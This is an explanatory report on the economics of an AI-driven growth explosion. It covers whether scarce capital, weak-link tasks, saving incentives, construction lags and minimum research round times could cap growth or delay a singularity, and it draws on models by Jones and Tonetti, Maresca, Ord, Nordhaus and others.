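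Suppose the interest rate starts at 5 percent and doubles every 35 years. With the same impatience and η as before, planned consumption growth rises from 2 percent a year to 4.5 percent after 35 years and 9.5 percent after 70. Consumption can keep accelerating only if output does too, so people who follow the rule have to keep investing.

The exception is that η might rise without limit, and fast enough, as people get richer. For planned consumption growth to stay at 2 percent in this example, η would have to rise from 2 to 4.5 and then to 9.5. People would have to become so satisfied with what they had that they wouldn't postpone consumption even for very high returns.

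The same incentive appears in the example where b is 0.6 and nobody invests. A new machine initially earns about 6 percent a year after subtracting wear. By year 20, technology is 2.6 times as advanced and only 37 percent of the capital is left, so a new machine would earn about 51 percent. People would keep consuming everything they produce at that point only if η were about 18, but it is usually between one and three in economic models.

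Trammell and Korinek note that automation changes who receives income, which could affect how much is saved. People who live mainly off capital currently save more than people who live mainly off wages, so a shift of income to capital owners could raise saving. But in other models they review, retirees own most of the capital and discount the future heavily, so saving could fall.

The rule also assumes that savers expect to live to enjoy the returns. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains that people who expect AI to kill everyone would want to spend their money now. In the Euler equation, a yearly risk of death works like added impatience. A 20 percent yearly risk would greatly reduce the incentive to invest, but not enough to cancel a 51 percent return.

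### Expecting to be rich

Expected wealth can lower saving before the explosion. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save today, and many would rather borrow. They can't all borrow, so interest rates have to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this reasoning in *AGI and the EMH* to argue that low real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans mean that markets either don't expect transformative AI in that time or are badly wrong.

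Interest rates are an uncertain guide, though. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent but the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. In the same model, the extra return on shares over safe loans rises from 6 to over 20 percent, so a low safe rate doesn't mean that investing in machines earns a low return.

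Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, adds a motive to save more. In his model, identical households know that transformative AI may arrive but not when. If it arrives, technology growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year, and AI takes over all human work. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the income from it goes to whoever controls the AI, and richer households control more. How much more depends on a parameter called wealth sensitivity. If it is zero, every household gets an equal share. If it is one, a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more AI labour, and if it is four, the same household gets 46 percent more.

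Maresca took the households' beliefs about timing from the forecasts of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The table shows the interest rates in the first year, before AI has arrived.

| Wealth sensitivity | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
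| 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Interest rates in the model are high even though households save a lot. Only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour, so lenders demand extra interest to make up for the share they lose by lending instead of holding capital. Saving starts at about 80 percent of output and gradually lowers the ordinary return on capital. Competing for shares by saving more is also futile, because households that all save equally end up with equal shares and have only consumed less. Maresca calls the saving rates "admittedly extreme" and expects real-world frictions to moderate them.

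Without the competition, expected wealth lowers saving, as described above. For the first 5 to 12 years saving is negative, meaning that households consume part of the capital stock. The closest a real society could come to this is to stop investing for those years, which would delay the singularity but not prevent it. In the example with b at 0.6, twelve years without investment leave 55 percent of the capital. If people then invest only enough to replace what wears out, the singularity comes in about year 55 instead of year 40.

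Maresca's result depends heavily on his assumption that the amount of AI labour is fixed, so that one household can gain only at another's expense. If people could build more AI workers, they would have less reason to compete for the existing ones, though building them would require investment.

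## Can scarce capital cap output even if technology becomes unlimited?

The proof that capital cannot remove an explosion relies on the output equation's assumption that better technology can make up for any shortage of machines. But a restaurant with one stove gains little from a thousand more cooks, however skilled. Similarly, if technology only makes workers more productive, and machines and workers are poor substitutes for each other, a shortage of machines can limit output even as technology keeps improving.

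An explosion in AI software could put a whole economy in this position. It might supply an almost unlimited number of virtual workers, but at first they would have only the existing factories, vehicles and power stations to work with.

### Unlimited workers and the same machines

Economists describe limited substitution with an equation in which the elasticity of substitution, ε, is constant but need not equal one. If α is capital's share of income at the start and the subscript 0 marks starting values,

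Y/Y₀ = [α (K/K₀)^(−m) + (1 − α)(AL/A₀L₀)^(−m)]^(−1/m), where m = (1 − ε)/ε

Here A multiplies only labour. As ε approaches one, the equation becomes the output equation used so far, with σ = 1 − α. When ε is below one, m is positive and the scarcer input affects output more.

Now let A rise without limit. The labour term shrinks to zero, which leaves

Y/Y₀ = (1/α)^(1/m) · K/K₀

Output is now proportional to capital, and no further improvement in A can raise it.

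In the invented economy, where α is one third and capital is worth three years of output, unlimited technology triples output at once if ε is 0.5. Yearly output then equals the capital stock, so saving 25 percent of output adds 25 percent a year to capital. Wear removes 5 percent of capital a year, so capital and output both grow 20 percent a year. If ε is 0.25, output jumps by 44 percent and then grows 7 percent a year.

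| ε | Output right after technology becomes unlimited | Growth per year from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 times as high | 7% |
| 0.3 | 1.6 times | 8% |
| 0.4 | 2.1 times | 12% |
| 0.5 | 3 times | 20% |
| 0.6 | 5.2 times | 38% |
| 0.7 | 13 times | 103% |
| 0.9 | 19,700 times | 164,000% |

Growth is exponential in every row, so there is no singularity. But the cap on the growth rate is low only when ε is well below one. At 0.7, output more than doubles every year, so few people would notice that the growth rate had stopped rising.

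Saving also matters much more than under the output equation, where it couldn't change the date of the singularity. With ε at 0.5, saving half of output would raise growth from 20 to 45 percent a year, and saving less than 5 percent would make the economy shrink.

### Technology that improves the machines

The cap disappears if technology is factor-neutral, meaning that it multiplies the combined output of capital and labour. The table applies the technology path from the 40-year example to the invented economy, with ε = 0.5 in both output columns.

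| Year | Technology | Output, technology improves only labour | Output, technology is factor-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 30 | 16 | 9.7 | 23 |
| 36 | 100 | 28 | 148 |
| 39 | 1,600 | 56 | 2,390 |
| 40 | infinite | 70 | infinite |

When technology improves only labour, output has risen 70-fold by year 40 and continues to grow at 20 percent a year, with no abrupt change in that year.

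Capital-augmenting technology, which makes each machine do the work of several, also lifts the cap when combined with unlimited labour-augmenting technology. Output is then proportional to capital multiplied by its productivity. If machine productivity grows by only 2 percent a year, output growth in the ε = 0.5 case rises from 22 percent a year to 47 percent after 35 years and 97 percent after 70, which is superexponential growth without a singularity. If machine productivity becomes infinite at a finite date, output does too.

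If technology makes only capital more productive, labour becomes the scarce input and caps output instead. With ε at 0.5 and a fixed amount of labour, infinitely productive machines would raise output by only 50 percent.

Whether scarce capital can prevent a singularity in output therefore depends on what kind of technology research produces. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) measured labour-augmenting and capital-augmenting technology in American private business from 1950 to 2023. The first grew 2.3 percent a year, while the second shrank 1 percent a year. Taken at face value, these figures imply that research has produced labour-augmenting technology, which would leave capital as the limit on output.

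### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti explain the figures differently. They divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do, and assume that firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.3. Every task is essential, so output stays finite even if most tasks are done in unlimited amounts. They call these essential tasks weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates the idea with desktop computers. These have 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but their owners are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

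When automation lets workers concentrate on fewer tasks, as in the earlier example, the gain appears in the statistics as labour-augmenting technology. The existing machines have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less capital, and measured capital productivity can fall even while the machines themselves improve.

To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how many were automated in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did each year.

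At an elasticity of 0.3, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks shows up as a 1.43 percent gain in labour productivity. Automation then accounts for about 2.4 percent a year, slightly more than the measured growth of 2.3 percent. That leaves almost no improvement in how well people do each task, apart from the effects of education, which official statistics count separately. Yet overall productivity grew 1.2 percent a year, so the gains must have come from the machines. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

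So research seems to have mostly improved machines, which is what an economy would need to escape a cap set by scarce capital.

Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and the result depends heavily on it. If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They also have to assume that the tasks firms automate are, on average, at least as labour-intensive as the ones people keep. The reported gap across the industries studied fell between drafts, from 5 points or more in the February version's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), to 3 or more in the March version.

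This growth came from machines taking over more tasks as well as from better machines. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Machines' share of income would have fallen from about a third to almost nothing, because increasingly productive machines would have been confined to the same tasks. The economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth with an elasticity of 0.3, or 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1. In a February talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they had attributed only about half of past growth to automation.

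### The small gain from unlimited software

The same reasoning gives a formula for what an economy gains if one input becomes unlimited and nothing else changes. If that input earns a share v of income, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − v))^(ε/(1−ε))

The earlier tripling of output is the case where labour, which earns two thirds of income, becomes unlimited. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which accounts for about 2 percent of American output, and to the cognitive half of human labour, which accounts for about a third. The last two rows of the table extend it to larger shares.

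| What becomes unlimited | Share of income | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | +0.7% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all labour | 33% | +14% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| All labour | 67% | +44% | 3 times | 27 times |
| Everything except natural resources | 95% | 2.7 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With an elasticity of one half, infinitely productive software would make the economy only 2 percent richer. The output equation has an elasticity of one, and in the earlier illustration with σ at 0.1, a millionfold gain in software efficiency quadrupled output. This difference accounts for most of the disagreement between economists and people who expect a software explosion to transform the economy.

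But the formula assumes that software does the same tasks as before, only infinitely well. It leaves out the main way AI software could matter, which is by taking over additional tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's own accounting, most past growth came from machines doing this. The formula also leaves out any research the software might do.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti include both effects in a model where the economy spends part of its output on research, research improves machines and people, and firms automate tasks as machines become cheaper. They set φ to −2 and assume the population grows 1 percent a year.

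The first simulation assumes that past trends in American private business continue. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would have been with constant growth. The second simulation assumes that machines in every industry improve relative to people as fast as they have in the computer industry, by 9.5 percentage points a year instead of 3.6. Growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people always have to do some of the tasks.

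They simulate each future under different assumptions about the last few tasks:

- If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the 0.5 percent a year at which people are assumed to get better at those tasks.
- If machines eventually do everything, output depends only on capital and its rising productivity, and it becomes infinite in finite time even in the first simulation.
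- If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, either outcome is possible.

In the first simulation, these assumptions give almost identical paths for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from growth figures which one is right until long after the important decisions about AI have been made.

### When the model still explodes

If human tasks shrink towards zero, capital's share of income settles at a constant level. The economy then behaves as it would under the output equation, even though tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Each year's automation moves tasks from people to machines, which offsets the tendency of better machines to earn a smaller share of income.

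Let θ_K be the percentage by which 1 percent more ideas improves machines at their tasks, and θ_L the same for people. The economy explodes if

Φ = r · [θ_L + θ_K α/(1 − α)] > 1

where r is the return to research and α is capital's long-run share. This is the condition found earlier for research that needs capital, with b equal to λ and σ/(1 − α) written out for technology that improves machines and people at different rates.

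In the first simulation, r is one third, θ_L is 0.5, θ_K is 4.13 and α is about 0.36, which makes Φ about 0.95. The economy slowly approaches a growth rate of 19 percent a year. If the population were constant, economic growth would eventually fade. In the computer simulation, θ_K is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

Because 0.95 is so close to one, small changes would make growth explode in the first simulation. With the other numbers unchanged, a long-run capital share of 38 percent would be enough, and the actual share in 2023 was 42 percent. Changing only φ, from −2 to −1.8, would also be enough.

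An economy that barely meets the condition for an explosion takes a long time to reach one, though. Jones and Tonetti approximate the time to the singularity as 1/((Φ − 1)g), where g is the initial growth rate. With a capital share of 42 percent and initial growth of 2 percent, this gives about 300 years. With the higher estimate of r from earlier, 0.6, it gives about 70 years. The approximation underestimates the time in the computer simulation, giving 23 years when the full model takes about 40, because people still have to do the remaining weak links in the meantime.

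So these results support slow acceleration more strongly than they support the absence of a singularity. In this model, scarce human labour causes the delay. Capital would be the main constraint only if machines took over more tasks without improving.

### Objections to the slow forecast

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) responds to an earlier version of the paper. Coey accepts the paper's account of past growth but doubts that it can forecast the effects of AI, and he suggests several changes to the model.

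In the model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but Coey expects companies to aim research at the tasks holding production back, because improving those would be the most profitable. This is a serious problem for the slow forecast. However, the last tasks may have remained manual because they are the hardest to automate, and the history that Jones and Tonetti use already reflects the profit motive to automate them.

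Coey also objects that the model has only one kind of idea, so AI can't improve AI any faster than it improves everything else. He adds that AI could make existing knowledge easier to search and combine, which would raise φ, and help researchers choose better experiments, which would raise λ. In the calculation above, a small increase in φ is enough for an explosion, but a quick explosion would need a much larger increase.

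Coey's suggestion of digital workers is the most directly relevant to capital. He would add a stock of AI workers that grows through investment and wears out, which could relieve the shortage of human labour. The economy could then build the input that now holds it back, but it would have to pay for those workers and the machines they use. He also points out that people often work with AI on a task, so better machines could make people more productive at the weak links too. Coey hasn't built a model with these features, and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model".

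The blogger at Bayesian Investor disputes the assumption that people will remain essential for decades. He heard Jones speak and read a version of the paper in which the fastest scenario reached 13 percent growth by 2040, but he expects at least 30 percent by then. He predicts that by around 2030 robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person. After that, he argues, the low elasticity will stop mattering, because the remaining weak links will be things like energy rather than human labour.

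This criticism is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes once machines can do everything. The disagreement is over when that happens. The blog's main evidence is AI's rapid progress on benchmarks, which mostly test cognitive work. Its author simply claims that the pattern will extend to physical tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they cannot show whether anything has changed recently.

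In the invented economy, people save a quarter of output. At that rate, even with capable robots, 30 percent growth would require each unit of capital to produce about 1.4 units of output a year, roughly four times as much as at the start. Robots would have to be cheap relative to what they produce, or people would have to save much more.

### How easily do capital and labour replace each other?

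Most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.3 from Gechert and colleagues, who combined many earlier studies, estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval, and a 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 from Alwyn Young. In the first table above, once technology becomes unlimited, elasticities from 0.3 to 0.7 correspond to growth of 8 to 103 percent a year. The estimates therefore make a cap on output plausible but barely narrow down how high it would be.

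Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour describe economies where both change gradually. Nobody has observed what happens when effective labour rises a thousandfold while the factories stay the same. The elasticity tends to be higher when firms have time to redesign production.

The type of capital that is scarce also matters. A study of 16 rich countries over two centuries, whose abstract appeared on Marginal Revolution (2025), finds that machinery substitutes for labour but buildings complement it. If that is right, an economy with a huge supply of virtual workers could run short of buildings before machines.

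For computers, the history of prices and spending suggests an elasticity of substitution below one. Computing power has become far cheaper and more plentiful, but Jones and Tonetti show that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have responded to lower prices by spending a larger share on them.

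### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposes a way to look for an approaching singularity in economic data. He starts from a model in which only information capital improves, and he groups all other inputs as labour. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below one, labour eventually holds output back and growth per person stops. If it is above one, information capital accounts for a growing share of production, and growth rises without limit. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving 10 percent a year, growth in his simulation becomes extreme after about 70 years. For practical purposes, he defines a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year.

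Nordhaus also considered whether consumers might shift their spending towards the industries that improve fastest, which would speed up growth. He found that they had tended to do the opposite, but this slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

His main tests concern production, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since updated half of them. The lab compares recent data with simulations based on trends up to 2019 and rates each indicator's support for a transformation as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong. The table shows its July 2026 ratings.

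| Test | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of capital and labour above one | Unclear, around one | Left out as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, but about a century from a singularity | Strong |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No | Left out because the direction is unclear |
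| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Yes, but more than a century away | Strong for software and R&D, mild for equipment |
| Productivity gains missing from the statistics | No | Left out as too hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The lab rated twelve indicators, including some it added itself, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It rated two as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Output growth was close to its historical average, which also counts against Jones and Tonetti's computer simulation as a description of the present, because growth in the simulation would already be above 4 percent a year.

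However, Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, that American productivity rose about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. One good year could easily be noise, and the lab's tracker still showed no break in labour productivity several months later.

The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the lab deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence and both indicators were already rising before modern AI. Capital's share is also a poor test of whether growth will hit a cap. It rises towards 100 percent both in Nordhaus's explosion and in the capped economy at the start of this section, where it would reach about 60 percent in year 30 and 100 percent in year 40.

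The test of capital relative to output has a similar weakness. Nordhaus adjusts capital for quality and expects it to grow faster than output. But in the earlier example where factor-neutral technology exploded, capital fell far behind output, so a falling capital-output ratio is not evidence against that kind of singularity.

### Computing power and research labour

The cap discussed so far limits output, but technology could still become infinite. If research is also capped, technology may not explode either. AI researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to think, so whether research is capped depends on how far better or more numerous researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

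Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a software explosion could happen without more chips. But when they accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed to improve the most advanced models, the elasticity fell to about zero. They warn that their data were limited, especially on wages and on how much computing power goes to research.

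At an elasticity near zero, extra AI researchers add almost nothing if the number of experiments stays fixed. Research effort R stops growing, so technology follows the earlier path for a fixed number of human researchers, and its growth slows over time. Better software still adds research labour, but the added labour has no effect. Progress then depends on building more computers. At Davidson and Houlden's median return of 1.2, if computing power grew 50 percent a year, software efficiency could grow 60 percent a year.

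This is the strongest form of the argument that capital can prevent a singularity, because here scarce capital stops technology itself from advancing. The argument fails if better software greatly reduces the capital needed for each useful experiment. Whitfill and Wu's opposite results show that we can conclude little from the data.

People can be the bottleneck in research too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a model in which AI can do only a fraction of research tasks and human researchers do the rest. With the paper's elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited computing power would multiply research effort by at most 6 if AI could do half the tasks, and by at most about 370 if it could do 90 percent.

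### Land and natural resources

If machines could do all the work, people could build every input except land and other natural resources. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where capital and labour, now including AI labour, have a joint exponent ᾱ, and fixed resources have the remaining 1 − ᾱ. With σ equal to one, the earlier formula for steady growth becomes

g_Y = g_A/(1 − ᾱ)

With the resource share of 5 percent used earlier, ᾱ is 0.95 and output grows 20 times as fast as technology. Technology growth of 1 percent a year therefore supports output growth of 20 percent a year.

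If technology stood still, fixed resources would end growth very gradually. Each doubling of capital and AI labour would lower output per unit of these inputs by 3.4 percent. An economy that started out growing 30 percent a year, net of 5 percent depreciation, would still be growing about 20 percent a year once its capital had risen a thousandfold.

All of this assumes an elasticity of one between resources and everything else, which keeps the resource share at 5 percent however scarce resources become. If resources are harder to replace than this, their share rises as the economy grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited amounts of everything else would raise output at most 20-fold, and at 0.25 less than threefold (last row of the earlier table).

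Technology can lift this cap too, if it lets people produce more from the same resources. Nordhaus points out that the energy needed for a single computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Computing is an unusually favourable example, though, because farmers and steelmakers can't shrink their products the same way.

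## How long can the time needed to build capital delay the explosion?

In the equations so far, saved output becomes working machines at once, but real construction takes time. If technology could explode with a fixed capital stock, which requires x to be above zero, the singularity occurs despite this lag. If it couldn't, a lag of any length rules out a singularity, though growth can still keep accelerating.

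### A fixed construction lag

Suppose that investment becomes working capital only after τ years. The capital equation is then

dK/dt = sY(t − τ) − δK

where Y(t − τ) is output τ years earlier. We can follow this economy through one interval of τ years at a time. In the first interval, all new capital comes from orders that people placed before the start, so the capital stock stays finite whatever happens to technology. If x is zero or below, technology can't explode with finite capital, so technology and output stay finite too. Output in the first interval pays for the capital that arrives in the second, which is therefore also finite, and so on. Every date falls in one of these intervals, so nothing becomes infinite at any date.

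A two-year lag is realistic for computer chips. *GATE* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI that presents an economic model of the same name, cites a study of 635 chip plants built between 1990 and 2020. The plants took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region.

Suppose capital and research reinforce each other so strongly that the growth rate of capital is proportional to the capital stock, and capital at first grows 10 percent a year. Without a lag, dK/dt = 0.1 K², and capital becomes infinite in year 10. With a two-year lag, dK/dt = 0.1 K(t − 2)². In the table, capital ordered before the start adds a tenth of the initial capital stock in each of the first two years.

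| Year | Capital, no lag | Capital, two-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 10 | infinite | 3.1 |
| 15 | no value | 10 |
| 20 | no value | 150 |
| 22 | no value | 1,600 |
| 24 | no value | 90,000 |

The lag delays a tenfold rise by six years and a thousandfold rise by almost twelve. Growth still speeds up without limit, and eventually the number of digits in the capital stock doubles every two years.

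More generally, the condition for an explosion that depends on capital also determines whether growth keeps accelerating with a lag. Once growth is very fast, the logarithm of capital is multiplied by about α + σb/(1 − φ) every τ years. This factor is above one exactly when the earlier condition, [σ/(1 − α)] · [b/(1 − φ)] > 1, holds. In the example with α = 0.8 and φ = −2, the factor is 1.13.

A lag has little effect on an economy that grows slowly. If output grows at the rate g and capital takes τ years to build, the output that paid for today's new capital was e^(−gτ) times today's output. With a two-year lag, it was 6 percent smaller than today's output at 3 percent growth, 45 percent smaller at 30 percent growth and 86 percent smaller at 100 percent growth.

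A lag also slows the economy from the last section, where unlimited virtual workers share a limited stock of machines. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output equals capital, and growth settles where

g = 0.25 e^(−gτ) − 0.05

A two-year construction lag cuts growth from 20 to 14 percent a year. If machines replace workers fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, the same lag cuts growth from 103 to 42 percent. Construction time can therefore limit growth a great deal even in that case.

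### When ideas can explode without new capital

If x is above zero, technology explodes even if the capital stock never grows. In the 40-year example, people only have to replace computers as they wear out, which they can do by ordering replacements early enough. The singularity then comes in year 40 even if a new computer takes a century to build.

A construction lag can still delay the singularity by slowing capital accumulation. Without a lag, the singularity comes after about 20 years if research computers are a constant share of a growing capital stock. With a lag, it comes later, but no later than year 40 as long as orders for new capital are enough to replace what wears out.

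A software explosion could be over before new construction has any effect. At Davidson and Houlden's median estimates, the earliest singularity comes about eight months after full automation, when a chip plant started on the day of automation would still be under construction.

### A maximum growth rate for capital

Another way to model slow construction is to cap capital's growth rate at some value m, because the supply of builders, machine tools and power lines is limited. Capital then cannot exceed K₀e^(mt), which is finite at every date. If x is zero or below, technology stays finite too, so there is again no singularity.

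If x is below zero, this limit is more restrictive than a fixed lag, because it also ends the acceleration. When people do a fixed amount of research and machines do the rest, the growth rate of technology can eventually be no higher than

g_A = b m/(1 − φ)

In the earlier example with α at 0.8, φ at −2 and b at 1, capital at first grew 10 percent a year, and the singularity came in year 100. If capital can grow at most 13 percent a year, the limit takes effect after about 23 years. Technology is growing 3.9 percent a year by then, and its growth rate levels off at 4.3 percent. Output growth settles at a constant rate near 15 percent a year, which is extremely fast by historical standards.

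If x is above zero, the singularity survives. The best that capital accumulation can do is to bring the date forward, and if capital grows at the maximum rate from the start, the date is

t* = ln(1 + bm/(x g₀)) / (bm)

This is the earlier formula for worn-out capital with growth in place of wear. The table shows both cases.

| Maximum growth of capital | Earliest singularity in the 40-year example | Long-run growth of technology with α = 0.8 and φ = −2 |
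|---|---|---|
| 0% | year 40 | 0% |
| 3% | year 28.5 | 1% |
| 13% | year 16 | 4.3% |
| 30% | year 10 | 10% |
| 100% | year 4.6 | 33% |

### Research takes time too

Both results for positive x assume that each improvement in technology speeds up research immediately. Ord drops that assumption and reaches a different conclusion about a strict singularity.

He starts with the general case in which technology follows some growth law dA/dt = f(A). At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of these times:

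t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth reaches a singularity if the sum of the doubling times is finite and f never falls to zero. For the law dA/dt = 0.02 A² given at the start of the report, the sum is 50 years. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, so the sum is infinite.

Some laws lie between these two. If dA/dt = A log A, the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. The doublings get shorter, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so technology never reaches infinity. If dA/dt = A (log A)², the times shrink roughly as 1/n², and their sum is finite. Ord suggests that the first law could arise if A counts AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. He admits that such cases are confined to a narrow range, and that duplicated effort or ideas getting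 harder to find could easily move growth outside it.

The zone becomes much wider if improvement comes in rounds. An AI system designs a better one, someone trains and tests it, and only then can the new system start on its own successor. The length of a round is the generation time mentioned earlier. If round n takes T_n, Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

- The round times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum.
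- Technology eventually passes every finite level.

To prove this, first suppose the sum is infinite. Then only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so technology is still finite on that date. If technology has a ceiling, even infinitely many rounds cannot take it past that ceiling. But if the sum is finite and technology has no ceiling, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and together they carry technology past every level.

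Larger gains per round cannot produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, round times fall as 1/n and each round multiplies the technology level A by 2^A. Growth is extremely fast, but there is no singularity. In another, round times fall slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and round n adds only 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity after about 100 times the length of the first round.

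For the same reason, a doubling time that shrinks to zero doesn't guarantee a singularity. Suppose every round takes a year and successive rounds multiply technology by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and then 1.5, but only ten rounds happen in ten years, so technology is still finite.

### Why a minimum round time matters

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. Some improvements, such as changes to the software around a model, take seconds. Others, such as better methods for training a model from scratch, take months, and a successor to the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips would take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of an AI system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if the slower parts don't change.

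If each round of research takes some minimum time, a singularity is impossible, even if research needs no new capital. This remains true when projects overlap. If every improvement takes at least a month to affect further research, progress this month depends only on technology that existed a month ago, so the interval-by-interval argument used for construction time also applies to research time. Unlike a construction lag, which affects only explosions that depend on capital, a research delay affects all of them.

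Growth can still be very fast when rounds have a minimum length. Suppose the first round takes six months, each round raises technology by 20 percent, and each is 10 percent shorter than the last. Without a minimum, infinitely many rounds fit into five years. If no round can be shorter than a month, the rounds stop shrinking after about 4.2 years. After that, there are 12 rounds a year, and technology grows ninefold every year. It reaches about 140 times its starting level by year 5 and nearly 8 million times by year 10.

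A short delay can also leave most of the path to a singularity almost unchanged. In the 40-year example, technology grows less than 10 percent a month until 20 months before the singularity, when it is nearly 600 times its starting level. If each improvement took a month to affect research, technology would reach that level only about ten months later. So although Ord's theorem is a strong argument against a literal singularity, it is a weak argument against the enormous growth that precedes one in the equations.

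Ord himself envisions four phases. AI capability first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, rounds shorten and growth accelerates. When rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some limit. Ord doesn't estimate how long each phase would last.

### Paying to build faster

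If the lag is fixed, spending more money can't speed up construction. Economists more often assume that it can, but at a rising price. A company that wants a building sooner can pay for night shifts and bid workers away from other projects. These extra expenses, called adjustment costs, are small when capital grows slowly and rise as its growth speeds up.

In *GATE*, the cost of ordinary capital follows a simple rule. If j is the new capital that people add in a year, as a share of the existing stock, they have to spend

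j + a j²/2

times the value of that stock. Here a is a timescale, which the model sets at one year. The rule for computers is steeper:

[(1 + a j)^χ − 1]/(χ a)

where a is two years, based on the construction times of chip plants, and χ is 4. The table shows what these defaults imply for the cost of each unit of new capital, compared with the cost when there is no hurry.

| New capital in a year, relative to the existing stock | Ordinary capital | Computers |
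|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.25 times | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 200% | 2 times | 39 times |

According to the paper's list of parameters, about 70 percent of spending is lost when people invest an amount equal to the whole capital stock in one year. But under the equation for ordinary capital, only about 27 percent is lost, and the other 73 percent becomes capital. The 70 percent figure therefore makes rapid construction look far more wasteful than it is in the model.

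The evidence behind these numbers is also thin. Estimates of the timescale for ordinary capital range from 0.1 to 10 years. The exponent of 4 for computers is based on a judgement that chip supply chains are harder to expand than ordinary industry, not on a measurement.

Unlike a maximum growth rate, adjustment costs never make faster growth impossible. They also don't change the condition for a capital-dependent explosion. When growth is very fast, adjustment costs make the growth rate of capital proportional to (Y/K)^(1/χ) instead of Y/K, with χ equal to 2 for ordinary capital. This divides the exponents on technology and capital by χ, so their ratio, σ/(1 − α), stays the same.

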